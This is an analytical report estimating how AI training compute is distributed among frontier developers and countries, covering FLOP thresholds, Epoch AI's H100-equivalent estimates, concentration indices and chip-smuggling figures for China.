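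Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave evidence for the first explanation on 4 December 2026. He stated that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some considerably less, including models that had advanced the frontier. He also said that outsiders generally overestimate Anthropic's training compute, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). His statement covers 2026 releases, so it doesn't directly correct Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, but it makes the upper half of the estimated range harder to believe.

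"Most" allows for exceptions, and a developer needs only one model above the threshold to count. In a discussion that backslashN (2026) started the next day on the forum LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*), Vladimir Nesov, who writes there about the size of training runs, suggested that Claude Fable 5 is such an exception. His working figure for it is 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He also cut his estimate for the Claude Opus 4 series from about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute to about 25,000. These are one careful outsider's guesses, but better estimates are often unavailable for the newest models.

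It is easier to estimate what a company could have trained than to find out what it did train. At 40% utilization and with 16-bit numbers, 100,000 H100s perform 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. At the end of 2025, SpaceXAI had the equivalent of about 600,000 H100s, the least of the five American developers that Epoch AI covers, so each of the five could have finished such a run within a month on a sixth of its chips or fewer. The evidence therefore supports a range, not a single count, for the number of developers above 10^26 FLOP in December 2026. There is good evidence that SpaceXAI is above the threshold, Anthropic probably is, and OpenAI, Google and Meta had more than enough chips to reach it.

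### Why the count is getting weaker

Public evidence on training compute has declined most for frontier models. Epoch AI has a compute figure for 38% of the models in its database, and *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) found that the models without one are predominantly frontier models. Almost none of the leading models released in the past year has even a crude estimate, and no developer has directly reported the compute of any model on Ritchie's timeline of leading models. *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, 2026) notes that existing estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more. An earlier extrapolation by Epoch AI projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, but outsiders now have no good way to check it.

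Even an exact training-compute figure is now harder to interpret, because training has two large stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as writing a program, and the developer adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. Multiplying parameters by tokens and by six gives an estimate for pretraining, where the size of the dataset is sometimes known. This formula leaves out the compute used to generate and learn from millions of attempts, and developers seldom disclose how many there were. Test scores don't help either, because models that reason at length before answering get higher scores by using more compute when they run. Epoch AI declined to estimate the training compute of o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from their scores for this reason.

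A count based on the training compute of each developer's newest flagship model can make a developer appear to shrink while its research is growing, as happened with OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* concludes that GPT-5, though the better model, had the smaller final run because OpenAI had not yet worked out how to scale up the later stage of training productively and, under pressure from competitors, did not take the time to do so on a larger model. Meanwhile, OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

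OpenAI and then Anthropic released charts of their models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, warns that pretraining loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning stage at all. Loss indicates how good a pretrained model is, but an analyst still has to guess how much compute the developer used to train it.

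Better algorithms also make the count less informative, because they let developers reach the same capability with less compute. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to them. Nesov guesses that methods new in 2026 triple what a developer gets from each FLOP, which would cut the compute needed for a model as strong as Fable 5 from 3 × 10^26 FLOP to about 10^26. With a little more progress, a developer could match Fable 5 without crossing the threshold. Conversely, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 did not seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, despite being trained on a record amount of data.

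People who want governments to control AI by monitoring large groups of chips have the most at stake here. backslashN called the Anthropic figures really bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute, since a small, unmonitored group of chips may soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, and that a model at the level of Fable 5 would take 10^26 FLOP even with the better methods. They can both be right for a while, but Nesov's figures imply that the gap between the compute a dangerous model needs and what an unmonitored group of chips can supply is narrowing.

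### Official counts

Governments can require developers to report training compute, which outsiders have to estimate. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will, and the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. The Act counts all the compute used to improve the model before release, so it avoids the problem with reinforcement learning.

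The Commission's list would still differ from a pure compute count. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, the Commission can add a model below it on other grounds, and a model not offered in Europe need not appear. An analyst would also have to group the listed models by developer.

California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, including compute for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The number of published frameworks roughly indicates how many large developers there are, but a company may publish one without being required to, and frameworks need not state how much compute any model used.

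So far the reporting has mostly informed regulators. Ritchie argued on 7 December 2026 that companies must already know their compute because they have to report it, and could publish it the same day. She described the public and independent researchers as mostly uninformed. McCandlish acknowledged that disclosure hurts Anthropic competitively, but judged the subject too important to keep secret. His statement gave an upper limit for most models but no specific figure for any.

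He also argued that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP on its own misses capable models, and that an incident involving Hugging Face had escaped regulation as a result. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported the California law, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 instead. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, that change would raise the number of developers above the threshold from two to twelve, before applying any revenue test.

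## Estimating each company's share of computing power

Analysts can often estimate how much computing power a company has even when they cannot tell how much went into its latest model, because chipmakers report sales, chip buyers report capital spending, and data centers appear in satellite images. Dividing each estimate by a total gives the company's share. However, companies rank differently depending on whether the estimates count the chips they own, rent or use.

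### Owners and users

Google owned AI computing power equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs, the chips Google designs for itself, supplied almost 4 million of those H100 equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest owners' combined share of the world's AI computing power rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

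Nobody publishes a list of who owns which chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with Nvidia's data-center revenue. Nvidia regularly tells investors that about half of this revenue comes from the largest cloud companies, but doesn't say how much each one bought. Epoch AI divides the revenue using analysts' estimates, then compares the result with each buyer's capital spending. Analysts put Meta's share at about 11% in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending even though Meta was investing heavily in AI, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. It assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon, but will have to revisit this rule because Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, plans to sell some directly to customers such as Anthropic.

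The five developers that Epoch AI covers look very different as owners and as users.

| Developer | Owned by the company, end of 2025 | Used by the AI developer, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Almost none | 1.74 million H100e |
| Google (Google DeepMind) | 4.98 million | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | Almost none | 1.19 million |
| Meta (Meta Superintelligence Labs) | 2.31 million | 1.00 million |
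| SpaceX (SpaceXAI) | About 0.55 million | 0.62 million |

The largest user of computing power owns almost none, and Google's lab uses less than a third of what Google owns. Among these five companies, ownership has an HHI of 0.50, equivalent to about two companies with equal shares. Use has an HHI of 0.22, equivalent to about four and a half. Ownership better indicates who could cut off a rival's supply, while use better indicates who can train and run models now. The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, because the ownership figures include chips that buyers have received but not yet installed.

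### From gigawatts to H100e: OpenAI

OpenAI's computing power is the easiest to estimate because the company has disclosed the electrical power of the data centers it uses. The figure was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the 2025 figure to H100e in several steps.

Epoch AI first considers what OpenAI's figure of 1.9 gigawatts refers to. Data-center operators quote either the power drawn by the computing equipment, called IT power, or that drawn by the whole building, including cooling, which is 1.1 to 1.7 times as much. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that OpenAI meant IT power, partly because a whole-building figure would imply that the company had just over 1 million H100e, which seems too few. It also allows for up to 50 megawatts of rounding and for some error in OpenAI's own figure, which it suspects is slightly low. The median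 after these adjustments is 1,950 megawatts.

OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts that last several years. Epoch AI therefore estimates OpenAI's mix of chips by assuming that those added each year match what Nvidia was selling, after a delay of up to six months for installation. By this estimate, at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.5 chips of the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, for every chip of the newer Blackwell generation.

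The last step turns watts into computing power. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and networking equipment. A GB200, the main Blackwell chip, needs about 2,090 watts and is 2.53 times as fast. A group of 1.48 H100s and one GB200 therefore provides 4.01 H100 equivalents (H100e) and draws about 4,240 watts, so one megawatt supports about 945 H100e, and 1,950 megawatts would support 1.84 million. Epoch AI's full model, which also includes OpenAI's older and less efficient A100 chips, has a median of 1.74 million H100e and a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

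The estimate depends heavily on the chip mix. The same 1,950 megawatts would support 1.34 million H100e if every chip were an H100, and 2.36 million if every chip were a GB200. Converting gigawatts to computing power with the same ratio for every company therefore tends to underestimate those with new chips and overestimate those with old ones.

Epoch AI then checks the result against money. The formula is

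H100e = yearly spending rate / (price of one H100e for an hour × 8,760 hours)

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2024 Anthropic was spending $3.58 billion a year on computing power and paying about $1.95 an hour for each H100 equivalent (H100e), which gives 209,000 H100e. For OpenAI, reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 gives 1.64 million H100e, within 6% of the estimate based on power.

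The agreement is reassuring, but the estimates agree less closely a year earlier. For the end of 2024, the estimate based on spending is 506,000 H100e and the estimate based on power is 384,000. Spending is the weaker method because it requires converting a yearly total into a rate on one date, and the December rate of a company growing this fast is far above its average for the year.

### The other four developers

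Anthropic has made no such disclosure, so Epoch AI relies on an OpenAI memo to investors, which estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Because OpenAI has an interest in making its rival look small, Epoch AI uses a wide range, from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide about 754 H100e per megawatt, made up half of the fleet, and that the other half provided about 977 H100e per megawatt. The median estimate is 1.19 million H100e.

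Anthropic uses an Amazon campus in Indiana and probably another in Mississippi. Together they held 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, and Anthropic rented many other chips, so a total above a million is plausible. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on compute as OpenAI in 2025, while its power in the memo is about three quarters of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference, though so could an error in the memo.

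Google's and Meta's total computing power is fairly well known, but how each company divides it internally is not. Epoch AI starts with the chips each company owns, subtracts those not yet running, and estimates how much of the remainder goes to the company's AI lab. The figures below are medians of many simulations, so multiplying them doesn't give exactly the final estimate.

| Step | Google | Meta |
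|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | 4.98 million H100e | 2.31 million H100e |
| Proportion already running | 69% | 74% |
| Chips running | 3.42 million | 1.72 million |
| AI lab's share of them | 46% | 52% |
| Rented from other companies | None counted | 0.09 million |
| Used by the AI lab | 1.58 million | 1.00 million |

Google's chief financial officer has indicated that about half of the company's AI compute goes to Google Cloud. That half includes some of DeepMind's use, because businesses buy access to Gemini through Google Cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, for an average of 46%. The research firm SemiAnalysis has estimated that training at DeepMind takes 40% of all Google's compute. This is hard to reconcile with the chief financial officer's figure, because adding Gemini's consumer chatbot could take DeepMind past half, and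 with the other half going to the cloud, almost nothing would remain for Google's advertising systems. Epoch AI uses a range of about 32 to 67% for DeepMind's share, and that uncertainty alone would put DeepMind anywhere from 1.1 to 2.3 million H100e.

Outside its AI lab, Meta uses computing power mainly for recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business. Analysts on a podcast guessed that recommendation took 50 to 60% of Meta's chips, and SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the compute Meta added in 2025 to the AI lab. Epoch AI estimates the lab's share at 33 to 81% and calls the estimate "vibe-sy".

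The estimate for SpaceXAI is the firmest, because nearly all its computing power was at two sites in and around Memphis whose chip counts SpaceX has disclosed. Those sites held about 554,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI adds roughly 61,000 for smaller sites and rented capacity. The dataset's announcement gave the total as 615,000, but its documentation gives a median of 635,000, which includes a one-in-three chance that part of an extension was already running.

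### The shares in December 2025

Epoch AI published these estimates in September 2026. The last two columns follow from the medians.

| Developer | Median H100e | 90% interval | Share of the five | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% | 7% |
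| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% | 4% |
| Total | 6.13 million | | 100% | 38% |

The squares of the five shares are 0.081, 0.067, 0.038, 0.026 and 0.010. They add up to an HHI of 0.22, which is equivalent to an effective number of about 4.5 developers. The HHI is close to its minimum of 0.20 for five developers, so computing power was spread quite evenly among them, although OpenAI had nearly three times as much as SpaceXAI.

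The developers' share of the world's computing power depends on the estimate of the world total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but that not all of it was running. If installation takes three months, about 16 million was running, and the five developers used 38% of it. If installation takes six months, about 12 million was running, and they used 51% of it. Dividing by the 20 million sold would give 31%, but that total includes chips not yet installed.

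Counting errors can also distort the total. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) recorded that its ownership data had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other", which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e. If the total is 5% too high, every company's share looks about 5% smaller than it is, so a 38% share would appear as 36%.

A large part of the world's AI compute thus lay outside the leading developers. It ran recommendation systems, image and video models, scientific work, and language models from smaller developers.

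### How far the errors could move the ranking

Epoch AI calculates its intervals by drawing each uncertain input at random from a plausible range, computing the result, and repeating the process many times. Its 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of the results.

If each estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and the errors are independent, the published intervals imply a roughly 40% chance that Google DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI, about a one-in-three chance that Meta had more than Anthropic, and a less than 10% chance that Anthropic had more than OpenAI. SpaceXAI was very probably fifth, although the top of its interval overlaps the bottom of Meta's.

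When two estimates share a source of error, overlapping intervals can exaggerate the doubt about which company has more computing power. In Epoch AI's example of two companies that own Nvidia chips, both would own more than estimated if Nvidia sold more than analysts think, and their order might not change. This does little to settle whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind has more, because Google relies mainly on its own chips and the largest doubt about DeepMind is how Google divides its computing power internally.

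The HHI is much less uncertain than the ranking, so an analyst can be fairly confident about how evenly compute was spread among these five developers without knowing who had the most. If Google DeepMind had the highest value in its interval and the other four had the lowest in theirs, the HHI would be 0.28 and the effective number 3.6. At the other extreme, the intervals allow OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta to have had 1.25 million H100e each and SpaceXAI 0.70 million, which gives an HHI of 0.21 and an effective number of 4.8. Both cases require a particular combination of errors in all five estimates, so the true effective number is probably close to 4.5.

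### Compute that two companies could claim

Epoch AI tries to leave out the compute on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models, and its high estimate for that compute is about 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. Adding that much would raise OpenAI to about 2.2 million H100e and lower the effective number from 4.5 to 4.3. The case for leaving it out is that OpenAI probably can't take those chips away from Microsoft's customers and use them for research, and since April 2026 OpenAI hasn't received a share of the revenue either. Epoch AI does include the equivalent compute for Claude, which was roughly 10% of Anthropic's total in 2025. Including this kind of compute for both companies, or excluding it for both, would widen OpenAI's lead.

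SpaceX's rentals have a larger effect. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, its first Memphis data center, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 holds about 276,000 H100e. Moving that amount from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the December 2025 figures leaves SpaceXAI with 0.34 million and raises Anthropic to 1.47 million, close behind Google DeepMind. The effective number drops to 4.3. The ownership figures would not change, because the chips still have the same owner.

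A developer can also lose rented compute quickly. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's filing for its stock-market listing, under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either company may end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Anthropic has since signed a second agreement. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the two will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and either side can give notice on the first agreement from January 2027. Google has also agreed to rent 110,000 of SpaceX's chips from October 2026. The HHI treats a developer that owns its chips the same as one that could lose them in three months if they have equal shares of compute in use.

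### Developers missing from the table

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), the five developers in the table, all American, each probably had more compute than any AI developer outside it in 2025 and 2026. That may well be right, but calculating an HHI also requires estimates of the other developers' compute.

Microsoft and Amazon are the clearest gaps in the estimates, since Epoch AI acknowledges that it knows little about how much compute their AI labs receive. The estimates also leave out Chinese developers. Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI compute but can rent more abroad.

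If one missing developer had 600,000 H100e, about the same as SpaceXAI, the effective number would rise from 4.5 to 5.2. With two such developers, it would be 5.9. Leaving developers out can thus change the result more than all the errors in the five estimates combined, and it always makes compute look more concentrated than it is. The figure of 4.5 is best read as describing the five largest American developers rather than all frontier developers worldwide.

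### Evidence from later in 2026

Epoch AI's table stops at December 2025, and Epoch has no formal forecast for the end of 2026. The best new evidence comes from Anthropic, which made its finances public in October before selling shares. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a November Epoch AI analysis by Josh You.

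The spending formula gives a rough estimate of the computing power this bought. A quarter has about 2,190 hours, so $10 billion pays for an average of 3.0 million H100e at $1.50 an hour each, or 1.8 million at $2.50. Prices have risen, and some recent deals cost far more. Google is paying SpaceX $920 million a month for chips that Epoch AI puts at around 280,000 H100e, or about $4.50 an hour for each H100e. Anthropic's average therefore seems more likely to have been closer to 2 million than 3 million. Even 2 million would be well above the 1.19 million of nine months earlier.

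Comparable figures for the other developers are incomplete. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and forecasts that Epoch AI cited in May gave OpenAI and Anthropic 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of the year. If those are right, Anthropic will have caught up with OpenAI, which had a third more power in December 2025. Epoch AI put SpaceX's two Memphis sites at about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026, of which about 1.1 million remained for SpaceXAI after the first rental to Anthropic. In September, *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reported a total approaching 1.44 million. The two totals are not directly comparable, because Morales counts chips and one Blackwell chip is worth about 2.5 H100e.

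Counting contracts for future capacity can overstate a company's current share of computing power. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes commitments of $542 billion to $567 billion, some of them for capacity that starts only between 2028 and 2031. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, while it had spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year. None of these future leases should count toward its share of computing power for 2026.

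H100e is also becoming a less complete measure of computing capacity. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power, the basis of H100e, grew only 2.6-fold. Developers with the newest chips can therefore serve more customers than their H100e share suggests.

How a company divides its compute between research and serving customers matters as much as its total compute for judging who might train the next leading model. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). OpenAI's split in 2025 was about even. If Anthropic was already using two thirds of its compute for research in December 2025, it had about 0.79 million H100e for research and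 OpenAI had about 0.87 million. OpenAI's lead would then be about 10% in research compute, compared with 46% in total compute.

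## Estimating each country's share of computing power

Epoch AI's estimates of how much computing power developers use cover only American companies, so they are little help in comparing countries. National estimates are instead based on chips, which can be assigned to countries by location, customs records, the owner's nationality or the user's nationality. The US share is above 70% under every method that produces a figure, while China's ranges from about 5% to 15%.

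| Rule | Date | United States | China | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of known clusters | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | 80 to 90% of the world's capacity |
| Customs and production records | Since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | Chips under vague or false customs codes |
| Nationality of the owner | End of 2025 | At least 71% | Just over 5% | Smuggled chips |
| Nationality of the user | None | No good figure | No good figure | Chips rented abroad |

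### Location of known clusters

A cluster is a large group of chips connected so that they can work on one task. Epoch AI collects public reports of clusters and records each one's country, owner, chips and electrical power. When a company announces only the power, Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from it. For example, it estimated that the 1 gigawatt Reliance Industries plans for a site in India would power 450,000 Nvidia chips. In May 2025, Epoch AI found that the US had about three quarters of the total performance of known clusters and China had 15%.

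Known clusters hold only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing power. Country shares calculated from them are therefore accurate only if the database misses the same proportion of computing power in every country, which is unlikely. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese data as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

Suppose the database covers 20% of American capacity, 10% of Chinese capacity and 15% of everyone else's. Dividing each country's recorded share by its coverage and rescaling to 100% gives the US 63% and China 25%. If the American and Chinese coverage rates are swapped, the US has 84% and China 8%. Nobody knows the coverage by country, so the database is good evidence that the US is far ahead but weak evidence of the size of China's share.

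### Customs and production records

Customs records cover many chips that never appear in a news story. The principle is

Chips in a country = imports − exports + domestic production

In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs and production data to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

Customs data are a poor guide to how many AI chips a country imports. According to the website World Trade Atlas, the standard product codes lump AI chips together with ordinary processors, memory and PCs. AEI, an American think tank, notes that the US uses about a quarter of the world's chips of all kinds and makes about 10% of them, but accounted for only 3% of the world's recorded chip imports in 2023. Many of the missing chips presumably arrive inside phones, cars and computers, which customs officers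 don't record as chips. AI chips often arrive inside servers, so a count of chip imports alone will miss those.

Mismatches between two countries' records of the same trade can point to smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so importers there have less reason to hide them than exporters do. Chinese customs records therefore probably include some smuggled chips that sales data miss.

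Hong Kong complicates the count because trade statistics treat it separately from mainland China. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong in November 2026, waiting to go to the mainland. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so the stockpile is about 600,000 H100e. The chips are so far unused, but they amount to more than half of what Chinese companies had bought legally by the end of 2025.

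### Nationality of the owner

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. The Chinese share was roughly 1.1 million H100e out of a world total of about 20 million, and it has fallen over time. The five largest American owners held 71%, so the American share was at least that high.

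The ownership estimate relies on chip sales and company accounts, which are firmer evidence than news reports of clusters, but it leaves out smuggled chips. It also leaves out smaller Chinese chipmakers such as Cambricon, because Epoch AI tracks the sales of only five chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei).

### Nationality of the user

For judging what a country's developers can do, the user matters more than the owner. An analyst would need to calculate

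China's computing power by user = chips Chinese companies own + chips they rent abroad − chips they rent to foreigners

where the chips they own include smuggled ones. Nobody has a good figure for the chips they rent abroad. Cloud companies don't publish their customers by nationality, and renting is largely legal. As of April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), US export rules generally permitted Chinese customers to rent computing power outside China, subject to limits on its use and a check against sanctions lists. Every 200,000 H100e that Chinese developers rent abroad would add one percentage point to China's share of a 20-million world total.

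The user of a data center can be uncertain even inside China. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a data center in Inner Mongolia with about 123,000 H100e, and lists ByteDance only as its possible owner and user. Open-weight models raise another problem, because an American cloud company can run Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own chips for its own customers. Those chips are in American use, although the model is Chinese.

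### How many chips smugglers have moved

The US began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it also began requiring licenses for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Epoch AI uses two methods to estimate how much computing power smugglers moved into China. One tracks chips leaving the legal supply chain, and the other counts sales inside China.

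The first method uses indictments and investigative journalism from 2024 and 2025. The alleged cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two of them account for 90% of the computing power. In the larger case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of selling $2.5 billion of servers, or about 141,000 H100e, to a front company that sent them on to China. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 amount to about 111,000 H100e.

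Neither case proves that all those chips reached China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers there, and the missing Megaspeed chips could be elsewhere. Epoch AI therefore discounts the alleged amounts, then scales up the result to account for undetected schemes.

A simplified version of Epoch AI's calculation counts three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the rest, which comes to 191,000 H100e. Epoch AI then discounts for inaccurate reports, by 20% at the median, which leaves 153,000. Its central guess is that investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, which would make the true total four times as large, about 610,000. The median of its full simulation is 530,000.

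The detection rate matters far more than any other input. At 80%, the simplified total is 190,000 H100e, and at 10% it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI's 90% interval for this method is almost the same, 180,000 to 1.6 million. Its central guess for the detection rate draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it is hard to know how well these apply to chips.

The second method estimates the number of smuggled chips by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. Reporters for The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 dealers that year and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then raises the result because it estimates that about 18% of smuggled chips bypass dealers. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000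 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI's weighted average of the two methods has a median of 660,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging narrows the interval as if the two estimates were fully independent, but the same chips can appear in both, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider.

Other estimates fall within this range. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with an interval of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100e. Epoch AI's chip count is 23% higher than Zakaria's, but its H100e figure is 47% higher because Epoch assumes that a larger share of the smuggled chips were from Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell generation.

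Estimates of smuggled chips are easy to confuse because some count chips and others count H100 equivalents (H100e). *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips, which could be Epoch AI's count of 466,000 chips or Zakaria's 452,000 H100e. Those two estimates differ by a third when both are converted to H100e.

Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace how restricted chips are probably still being smuggled into China, including through purchases by universities.

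### Whether the estimates agree

Adding smuggled chips to the ownership figure should bring it close to the customs figure. Chinese companies legally owned about 1.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's smuggling study implies a similar number, since it estimates that the alleged cases total nearly 300,000 H100e, or a quarter of China's legal and domestic supply. Counting smuggled chips as China's leaves the world total at 20 million H100e, because that total already includes them as Nvidia sales.

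| Smuggled chips (H100e) | China's total | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 million | 5.5% |
| 290,000 (low) | 1.4 million | 7% |
| 660,000 (median) | 1.8 million | 9% |
| 1.6 million (high) | 2.7 million | 13.5% |

The customs figure of about 10% is one percentage point above the median and well inside the range. Ten percent of 20 million H100e is 2 million, which would mean that smugglers had moved about 900,000.

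This agreement is encouraging but not conclusive, because Epoch AI produced both figures and they may share some errors. The customs figure also counts foreign companies' chips in China, which the ownership figure leaves out, and it probably includes shipments from 2026. Including those shipments matters because Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power sold grows about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate the latest year's sales make up about 60% of all the computing power ever sold. It is also unclear how much smuggling customs records capture. At the Supermicro case's price of about $17,700 per H100e, the $3.2 billion gap in the Malaysian records would be about 180,000 H100e, roughly a quarter of the median smuggling estimate.

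Chinese official statistics can be used as a separate check. Citing state media, Trivium China (2026) reported in May that Inner Mongolia had 277 exaFLOPS of AI computing power (an exaFLOPS is a billion billion operations a second), roughly 17% of the national total, which implies about 1,630 exaFLOPS for China as a whole. Trivium China compares Inner Mongolia's computing power to that of SpaceX's Colossus 1, which has about 276,000 H100e. The two match only if the officials were counting 16-bit operations, in which case China had about 1.65 million H100e, slightly less than the 1.8 million in the table. If they were counting 8-bit operations, China had only half as much.

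### Rated speed and Huawei's chips

All these estimates count chips at their rated speed, which probably overstates China's share. By that measure, Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the main source of AI computing power in China, but its chips do less work in practice than they are rated for.

The best recent case study is of Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) began with satellite images. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so they estimated each building's power from the number and size of its cooling units. They excluded one zone of the campus because it had too few cooling towers for AI servers. Blurred fan blades and a plume of water vapor suggested which of the remaining buildings were running.

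Cottier and Bye then assumed that each building at Horinger held the chips Huawei was selling four months before the building opened. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Huawei's disclosures imply that a 910C is equivalent to 0.76 H100e, so the site has about 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world. They believe that only two other Chinese data centers are likely to match or exceed Horinger.

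Huawei's chips also need more electricity for the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the operating part of the site at 170 megawatts, which works out to about 480 H100e per megawatt, half of what the chip mix Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI provides. Comparing countries by electrical power therefore overstates China's share of computing power. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts 56 gigawatts of data centers in the US and over 24 in China at the end of 2026, about 50% and 22% of the world total, but these figures include data centers that do no AI work.

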